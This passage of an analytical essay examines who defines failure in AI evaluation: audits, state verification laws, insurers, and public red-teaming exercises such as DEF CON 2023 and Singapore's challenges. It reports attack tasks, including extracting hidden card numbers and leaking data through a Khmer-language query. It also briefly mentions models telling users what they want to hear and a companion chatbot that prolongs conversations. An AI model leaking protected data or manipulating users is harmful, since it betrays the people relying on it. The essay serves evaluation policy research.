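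A scale like this would help readers tell a brief look from a thorough investigation, which the word "audited" doesn't do. But an auditor can be confident in a finding without having looked for the right thing. An auditor might establish beyond reasonable doubt that the medicines company follows its policy on poisoning, but the policy might not mention doses. In that case, a weaker audit that covered doses could be more useful to the father.

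The people who promote audits also have interests. AVERI's funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune (2026). AVERI says it has also received money from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage expects that insurers might push developers to accept audits, and an insurance business could profit from that.

### Standards set by public authority

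Under Fathom's proposal, a government sets the criterion, which is the outcomes that AI systems must achieve, and licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) compete to check whether the systems achieve them. Companies that opt in get a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as "three separate entities, rather than one". Fathom's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares verification to a crash test and distinguishes it from an audit of whether a lab kept its word.

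The argument for dividing the work this way is that legislators can decide which outcomes matter but can't keep technical rules up to date. Specialists can revise a test every month without deciding what the public should care about. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* summarises a session in which a Fathom speaker gave child safety, data privacy, controllability and interpretability as examples of outcomes. Courts would presume that a verified company had taken proper care, but an injured person could try to prove otherwise.

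American lawmakers have taken up parts of the idea, and Kalkar and colleagues compare the results:

| Measure | Status | Who must have a system assessed | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since 2026, as a pilot | Nobody | Risks and harms that the state specifies |
| California SB 813 | Law since 2026 | Nobody | Safety and risk in general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since 2026, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | Catastrophic risks |
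| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Nobody | Whatever the verification organisation chooses |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Catastrophic risks |

Connecticut comes closest to Fathom's model. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, which will assess whole AI systems against the state's own standards. A chatbot that confuses pounds with kilograms could fail if those standards cover medical harm. Ohio's bill would let each organisation choose the risks it assesses. Developers would then no longer set the criterion, but a company could look for an organisation whose list suited it.

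California's law mainly sets out who counts as a verification organisation. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered people from conducting certain audits starting in 2029 and covers assessments of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian standard while national and international ones were still developing.

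Illinois requires audits, and the auditors must be financially independent of the developers. But the law, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, has each developer "retain" its auditor. The audit covers compliance with a section that also requires the developer to publish its own safety framework. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework will be applying a standard the company wrote.

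The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Public authorities set the four risks named in the Code, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own framework. The developer still finds the evaluator and sets its own risk tiers, and the Code requires "appropriate" access without defining it exactly.

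Public standards also have to be interpreted, because "child safety" is no easier to apply to a chatbot's answer than a sentence in a usage policy. Somebody has to decide whether it covers a wrong dose, how large the error must be and how many wrong answers in a thousand are too many. If legislators leave these decisions to the verification organisations, they will in effect let them write much of the criterion, so it matters who hires them.

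### Who hires the referee

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, criticises this part of the plan in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. In most current proposals, a developer would select and pay the organisation that certifies it. An organisation with a demanding test may lose customers to one with an easier test. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and agencies gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages.

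Under Fathom's model, the state licenses the testing organisations and could revoke the licence of one that was too lenient. That works if the regulator can recognise a lenient test. Gujarat's regulator could also revoke auditors' certificates, but auditors there still invented readings. Chatbot testing would be harder to supervise, because an organisation could report every result honestly and still interpret "child safety" leniently.

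Kalkar and colleagues would keep private verifiers but change who hires them. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund, and a separate administrator would assign and pay the verifier. Before testing, the verifier would write a plan stating its question, its methods and the evidence it needed, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If the company withheld evidence, the verifier could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by withholding it. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Two of the paper's writers work at Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company that would benefit from a larger market, but the same is true of many experts in this field.

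The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to test carefully and to charge careless developers more. LawAI elsewhere compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for it, whereas a company that insures the whole street pays fewer claims when fires don't spread. An insurer covering several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone.

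CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains why this may not work soon. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised controls exist, so they can't price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security. A legal duty to insure would help somewhat, because a developer that couldn't operate without a policy would have to answer the insurer's questions, but the insurer still wouldn't know how the answers should affect the price.

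Insurers also bring their own criterion for failure, which is whatever they may have to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. For example, suppose the medicines chatbot's dosing errors cause $10 million of harm a year, but families can trace only a tenth of that harm to the chatbot and win compensation for it. The insurer expects to pay $1 million, so it has no financial reason to demand a repair that costs $2 million a year, even though the repair would prevent $10 million of harm. For large, visible accidents, where victims know whom to sue, the insurer's interest is much closer to the public's, at least up to the policy limit.

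### The harms that verification may leave out

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on hiring software, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change much. Connecticut's pilot could raise a similar problem, because certification there will help companies defend themselves in civil cases. If the standard leaves out dosing errors and the law doesn't clearly limit what a certificate covers, the medicines company might use its certificate as a defense against the father.

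Kalkar and colleagues agree that the new schemes focus too much on catastrophe. They mention a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. They want verification to cover the businesses, schools and agencies that use AI, and to tie each finding to a particular version and use. A certificate for a model that drafts emails would then not cover the same model when it screens job applicants.

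A good argument against a wider scope is that qualified evaluators are scarce, catastrophes can't be undone, and some ordinary harms already have a regulator. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents found verification organisations useful mainly where harm would be severe or hard to reverse. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a company's internal tests, or existing rules for its industry, are sometimes enough. The argument is persuasive for an AI tool that recommends films, but less so for a chatbot used in children's medicine, where harm is also irreversible, unless a medical regulator is already examining the chatbot.

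A wider scope would also rely more on methods that are still immature. In September 2026 Huo reported doubts about the science of evaluation as well as the independence of evaluators. An independent assessor can still use a test that doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing from forensic science, in which reviewers check the evidence for a method before courts rely on it, and examiners sometimes receive test cases disguised as real ones. Verifiers would have to admit when no reliable method existed for a question. This rule is sensible, but legislators might then leave contested harms out of the standard because those harms are hard to measure.

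### Governments have interests too

If developers shouldn't write the criterion for failure, governments are the obvious alternative, because voters can remove them and they don't sell the models. But governments also have industries to promote, rivals to beat and political arguments to win.

In September 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Some of its tests covered risks that would matter to any buyer, such as how easily an attacker could hijack an agent built on each model. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The White House had asked for such evaluations in its AI Action Plan that summer.

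Testing whether models repeat state propaganda was legitimate, since such propaganda misleads users. CAISI also ran the test on American models, which made the comparison fairer. But it had no matching test for misleading claims that Washington might favour, so its results could count only one kind of political distortion as a failure.

In February 2025 the UK government changed what its own testers look for. It renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A state body has sound reasons to specialise in security, including its access to classified knowledge. Still, the change in ministers' priorities put the chatbot's story about female nurses and male surgeons outside the institute's focus, without any change in the models.

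The international network of such institutes has moved in the same direction, dropping "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NAAIMES (2026), its guidance for evaluators, says shared methods are needed partly to "support confident adoption" of AI. UK AISI similarly describes outside evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption. Better measurement can serve that aim honestly, because people have good reason to trust a well-tested product. But a government that wants its businesses to adopt AI quickly has some of the same reasons as a developer to prefer reassuring results.

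Governments can make a test harder to game without settling who should write it. In July 2026 NIST, which houses CAISI, launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Because the questions are hidden, developers can't train a model on them, but neither developers nor anyone else outside the agency can object in advance that the questions are slanted.

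Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to protect the body that licenses verifiers from political shifts. They would have lawmakers, rather than verifiers or developers, set the rules for which AI systems need verification. Europe's bank tests similarly require a supervisor to approve the scope. But a new majority could rewrite the rules for chatbots after an election.

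## Objectives set by users and affected people

Governments, insurers and assessors would bring their own interests to defining failure, as developers do. The people who use an AI system, or live with its effects, have the most direct interest in how it fails. Organisers have invited them into large public red-teaming exercises since 2023, but have seldom let them decide what counts as a failure.

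### Testers, judges and authors

Suppose the company behind the medicines chatbot invites a hundred parents to help make it safer. The company could give them its list of forbidden topics, such as poisoning, and ask them to make the chatbot break the rules. The parents would then be testing only for what the company counts as a failure. If one of them typed a child's weight in pounds and got a dangerous dose, the list would have no category for it.

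The company could instead show the parents some answers and ask which are unacceptable. The parents might object to a cold or confusing answer that the company thought was fine. But they would see only the answers the company picked, and many wouldn't recognise a wrong dose.

Or the company could ask parents, before writing any tests, what they would fear from such a chatbot when a child has a fever at three in the morning. Parents would then set the criterion for failure. Some would surely mention doses, and one might add that the family's scales show pounds.

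Any of these would let the company say it had involved parents, but the parents could add a kind of failure the company had left out only if they were authors.

### Twenty-one challenges in Las Vegas

The largest early red-teaming exercise used members of the public as testers. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked models from eight developers, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). Each person had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 set challenges as possible. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence led the design of the challenges "in equal partnership" with the model companies, the White House and civil society organisations. The developers, but not the participants, therefore helped decide what counted as a failure in the developers' own models.

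The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show how a fixed list of challenges influences what participants look for. One challenge was to extract a hidden credit card number, and another was to make the model claim that some group of people is less valuable than others. Five challenges about false information required errors that graders could confirm on Wikipedia. This gave graders a common reference, but it made errors about little-known people and places hard to report. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), quote a student who asked about her home town in India, "which even Google doesn't know", and got an answer with no specifics. The father's wrong dose might have qualified under "Bad math", the same category as any other arithmetic error.

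The credit card challenge drew 2,350 of the 17,469 conversations. Only 191 went to "Overcorrection", in which participants had to show that a model treated a minority group and a majority group inconsistently. The challenges appeared in random order, so their order doesn't explain the gap. Participants were competing for points, and extracting a hidden card number is probably much quicker than producing a convincing comparison between groups.

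Of the 6,384 conversations participants submitted, 2,702 (42%) passed. The slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match their own totals. The pass rate was 76% for faulty maths and 45% for legal misinformation, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. People submitted only conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, so these figures don't measure how often the models failed.

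OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' final report, which found that ordinary users can unintentionally push a model into telling them what they want to hear. They do this by volunteering their preferences as they chat, much as a hacker does when manipulating someone. But the event's data didn't show which developer's model gave each answer, so readers couldn't ask any one company to explain a particular failure. Staff from Cohere and Google, whose models were tested, helped write the report, though it describes its analysis as independent.

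### Opening the test to a whole country

In October 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* proposed making such exercises a regular public service, run with government bodies. It describes three that Humane Intelligence, where several of the paper's authors work, helped run in late 2024, but gives no figures for the failures that testers found.

The broadest exercise was a pilot with NIST, the US standards institute. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. They attacked three language models in three set scenarios, trying to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get facts wrong, and a film and TV guide reveal spoilers. Testers could not replace a goal, such as revealing spoilers, with one they cared about more.

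The next exercise took place at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, with a team drawn from the pilot's 30 highest scorers. They attacked office software from four companies, looking for six kinds of risk from a list NIST had published. The organisers also asked them whether the list was useful for red-teaming, so testers had some say over the criterion, but only after using it. They had been selected for scoring well under rules set by others, so anyone who had scored badly because the scenarios missed their concerns had no say.

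### Three concerns for each country

Singapore came closest to letting testers set the objectives. In November and December 2024, more than 350 people in nine Asian countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists the models as Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION. Before the testing, IMDA, the government authority that organised the challenge with Humane Intelligence, held workshops where the red-teamers helped identify the three main bias concerns in each country.

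That produced up to 27 concerns that a developer in California might never have listed. But IMDA had already decided that the subject was bias, so a participant who worried more about medical advice couldn't add it. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that the list of concerns drew on earlier work for a bias benchmark. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) thanks "annotators" separately from red-teamers, so judging was a separate job. The executive summary recommends also consulting people on the grading guidelines, so that the threshold for "harmful" fits what each society expects. This is sensible, because a list of local concerns does little good if graders use another society's threshold.

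The next edition almost entirely dropped the question of harm. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. They succeeded if they obtained a flag, a hidden piece of text, by permitted methods. This made participants testers again and left little room to dispute whether an attempt had succeeded.

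The participants' languages still affected what they found. One participant needed just over an hour and 58 techniques to get the data from an app in English, but the same app revealed it immediately when asked in Khmer whether it knew "any special words". This is a single example, but it shows that a varied group of testers can add to the findings even when they have no say in the criterion.

### Microsoft pays for outside expertise

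In July 2026 Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which includes gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Microsoft attaches no conditions to the gifts and says it doesn't want to steer the research towards its products. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and NYU (2026) reports the same sum. Tseng, whose lab the gift supports, studies how technology becomes part of people's relationships and how to anticipate its misuse, rather than the usual red-teaming subjects of weapons and cyberattacks.

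The labs can therefore write criteria for their own research, but the announcement doesn't oblige Microsoft to test its products against them. The other part of EXTRA is a network of specialists in particular attacks, languages and cultures who will join in red-teaming directly. Microsoft doesn't say who will define failure in those tests. The participants in both parts are experts who may know what users need, rather than a cross-section of users.

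Singh and colleagues describe how the AI Democracy Projects used outsiders to judge election information from AI models. The projects gave five models the same questions, and state and local election officials and other experts assessed the answers for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. Officials who answer voters' calls are well placed to notice errors such as a wrong deadline.

| Exercise | Main role of participants | Influence on the criterion |
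|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Testers | None, beyond the civil society groups that helped with the design |
| NIST pilot, 2024 | Testers | None reported |
| CAMLIS, 2024 | Testers | They reviewed NIST's list after using it |
| OLMo at DEF CON, 2024 | Testers who chose their own targets | A panel from the developer's side decided |
| AI Democracy Projects, 2024 | Judges | They rated answers on four qualities |
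| Singapore, 2024 | Testers and partly authors | They helped to list concerns within a set subject |
| Singapore, 2026 | Testers | None reported |
| EXTRA, 2026 | Researchers and specialist testers | Labs choose their own research questions; not stated for the network |

### Invited after the system is built

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people who organise or take part in red-teaming, and observed three public events. They found that organisers ask the public only to evaluate systems that companies have already built, not to shape systems still in development. They consider this a sign of unequal power. Testing this late also limits what a finding can change. One interviewee said that fully training a large model costs millions of dollars, so a red team's results may lead to some fine-tuning but wouldn't justify starting again. If parents had joined the medicines company at the design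 stage, they could have asked for a chatbot that always confirms the unit of weight, or one that gives no dosing advice at all, whereas once it is on sale they can only report wrong doses one at a time.

Testers often don't learn what happened to their reports. A consultant told the researchers that developers had talked about updating their safety filters and perhaps their content policy, but that he couldn't tell whether either had changed. Singh and colleagues compare this kind of participation to the "report" button on social media, which turns a complaint into a data point in a category someone else defined.

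They suggest starting instead from harms that people have experienced, and asking whether the person had a "reasonable expectation of safety". Their example is Jake Moffatt, who booked flights after a grandmother's death because Air Canada's chatbot wrongly indicated that a bereavement discount could be claimed afterwards. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A father who asks a medicines chatbot about a dose has at least as good a claim to a reasonable expectation of safety. But they say that one way to show this expectation is to have used the system within its usage policy. That would return some control to the company, which could write a policy against relying on the chatbot for doses.

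In much academic red-teaming, users have no role. None of the 22 people interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had worked with an expert from outside computer science on a red-teaming project. Interviewees tended to assess risk for people in general, often without asking "risk for whom", so they overlooked the particular vulnerabilities of children or older people. Eight used human raters, most without a particular rule for choosing them. Only three interviewees worked in industry, so the findings apply more to public test sets than to companies' internal practices.

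One interviewee's team did consult people when it built a test set about social stigmas. It reviewed papers and asked people which stigmas to include, but kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and "to people who live in the US", so the developers made the final choice. Any company that collects suggestions from users can filter them the same way, so outsiders need to see the suggestions it rejected as well as the final list.

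### When people disagree

Users disagree about harm. One researcher in the same interview study deleted 100 copyright prompts from a widely used test set because its labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. A man interviewed by Singh and colleagues said he was hard to offend, and doubted that any one set of guardrails could suit everybody, including people who aren't white, middle-class and middle-aged like him. These are individual views, and to measure how far whole groups differ, researchers would have to show the same answers to many raters from each group.

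Organisers often settle disagreements between judges by vote. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, three randomly assigned judges review each attempt, which succeeds if at least two approve it. If an answer contains an insult that only 30% of the available judges would recognise, the attempt has about a 22% chance of success (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³).

A larger panel doesn't solve this. Imagine a country with a mainland and an island that has its own language. A company hires seven mainlanders and three islanders to rate three answers from its chatbot:

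- a joke about a lazy fisherman, whose nickname is an old insult for islanders
- instructions for secretly tracking a former partner's phone
- an accurate account of a massacre of islanders by the mainland's army

An answer is a failure under majority vote if at least six of the ten raters object, and under an any-group veto if more than half of either group objects. The company could also report the share of each group that objected instead of a single verdict.

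| Answer | Mainlanders who object | Islanders who object | Majority vote | Any-group veto | Report by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | Pass | Failure | 0% and 100% |
| Phone tracking | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | Failure | Failure | 100% and 100% |
| Massacre | 5 of 7 | 0 of 3 | Pass | Failure | 71% and 0% |

The joke passes by majority vote, although every islander objected to it. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not change the result, because 300 islanders out of 1,000 raters would be outvoted just as three out of ten were. A company could even publish the vote as evidence that it had consulted islanders.

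Under the veto, the joke counts as a failure, but mainlanders can also make an accurate piece of history count as one. If the company trained its chatbot on that verdict, the chatbot would stop giving islanders a true account of what happened to them. A veto protects any group that objects, including a powerful one that dislikes being criticised.

Giving each group a veto also makes it more likely that an acceptable answer is rejected by mistake. Suppose there are ten groups of three raters, two objections are enough for a group to veto an answer, and each rater independently objects to 10% of acceptable answers. Each group would then veto 2.8% of acceptable answers, and the chance that at least one of the ten groups vetoes a given acceptable answer would be about 25%. Requiring all three raters to object would lower that chance to about 1%, but a group could then no longer veto an insult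 that only two of its raters noticed.

Reporting by group keeps the information that the other two rules discard. But it doesn't determine whether the joke counts as a failure, so a developer could publish "0% and 100%" and do nothing about the joke. The percentages are also unreliable when groups are small. If only half of all islanders minded the joke, three islanders chosen at random would still all object one time in eight. The method also requires raters to say which groups they belong to, but most people belong to several.

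A workable compromise would be to publish the results by group and treat a strong objection from any group as a reason for a second review, in which raters would explain their judgments, instead of as a final verdict. Many mainlanders who had not known the nickname might agree that the joke was insulting once the islanders explained it. The mainlanders who objected to the history would have to say what was false in it. Someone would still have to decide any remaining disagreements and sign the decision, but fewer disagreements would arise because one group knew something another didn't.

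The same applies to the father's case. If seven parents and three pharmacists voted on the chatbot's answer, the parents might all pass it because it was polite and clear, outvoting the pharmacists on a question of fact.

### Objections and replies

Lay users can't judge whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work, or whether a piece of code is a serious weapon. One expert in Singh and colleagues' study was annoyed that companies recruit testers with no background in AI or security, and asked why anyone should trust their results. The objection is right about lay people judging results in these fields, but it is weaker against letting them set objectives, since people can say which outcomes they most want to prevent and leave specialists to work out how they might happen. Singh and colleagues mention AIDS activists who weren't scientists but helped shape government-sponsored research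 in the United States. Lay testers can be useful in security too, as the Khmer speaker's question suggests.

Volunteers are also unrepresentative. The DEF CON organisers brought 220 students, most of them from community colleges, and a community group led more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a historic district of Tulsa, to the event, but it was still held at a hacker conference in Las Vegas. An auditing expert replied to Singh and colleagues that specialists like her are often *less* representative of the people who will use a chatbot. This matters less when volunteers look for failures than when they decide what counts as one. A single Khmer speaker can prove that an app leaks data in Khmer, whoever else takes part. But if volunteers write the criterion, people who couldn't take a day off work have no say in it, and that bias carries over into every later test. Organisers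 who want users to write criteria should therefore pay them and choose them deliberately, perhaps by lot from the groups most affected.

Wide objectives are hard to repeat, because a different hundred parents next year would report different worries. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found both fixed and open approaches among their interviewees. One had set 22 categories of risk in advance, which makes results easier to compare but may miss unexpected risks. Another read users' real conversations with a chatbot and sorted the risks he found into six kinds, which can reveal unexpected ones but depends more on his own judgement. A company can start with an open search and then build a fixed test from the results. Singapore's organisers said their 2024 exercise produced data for building benchmarks. The fixed test will become outdated as people find new uses for the system, so someone has to repeat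 the open search periodically.

The most serious objection is that participation can make a company look accountable without giving anyone power over it. A student who took part at DEF CON told Singh and colleagues that such events could widen who has a say in AI, but she also feared that companies were "just harvesting data" while looking good. Developers gain free prompts and good publicity, while several participants valued learning how easily models go wrong. One organiser thought the public didn't want to be involved in the details of design and just wanted protection. That may be true of most people most of the time, but they might not accept every definition of protection.

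A company could answer the objection by promising, before the exercise starts, to publish the concerns that participants raise, explain why it leaves any of them out of its tests, and later report what it changed. These promises would not give users a veto over a release, but they would make it harder for the company to consult users only for appearances.

### Where users should set the objectives

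Users are the best people to set objectives when the harm depends on what an answer means to the person who receives it, as with stereotypes, insults, misgendering and tone. They also know about everyday failures that no attacker would look for, such as a meal plan that ignores a religious fast or a companion chatbot that keeps the conversation going when the user tries to say goodbye. And they are well placed to set objectives for a product with a narrow purpose and a known audience, such as a tutor for ten-year-olds, because the organisers can identify the people affected and ask them.

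For pathogens, nuclear weapons and large cyberattacks, users can help decide how much risk is acceptable, but specialists should write the detailed failure criteria and judge the answers. Many other harms require both users' experience and specialist knowledge. In a test of advice on children's medicine doses, for example, parents would suggest realistic situations, such as a hurried question at night about a feverish child whose weight is given in pounds. A pharmacist would set the maximum dose and judge the answers.
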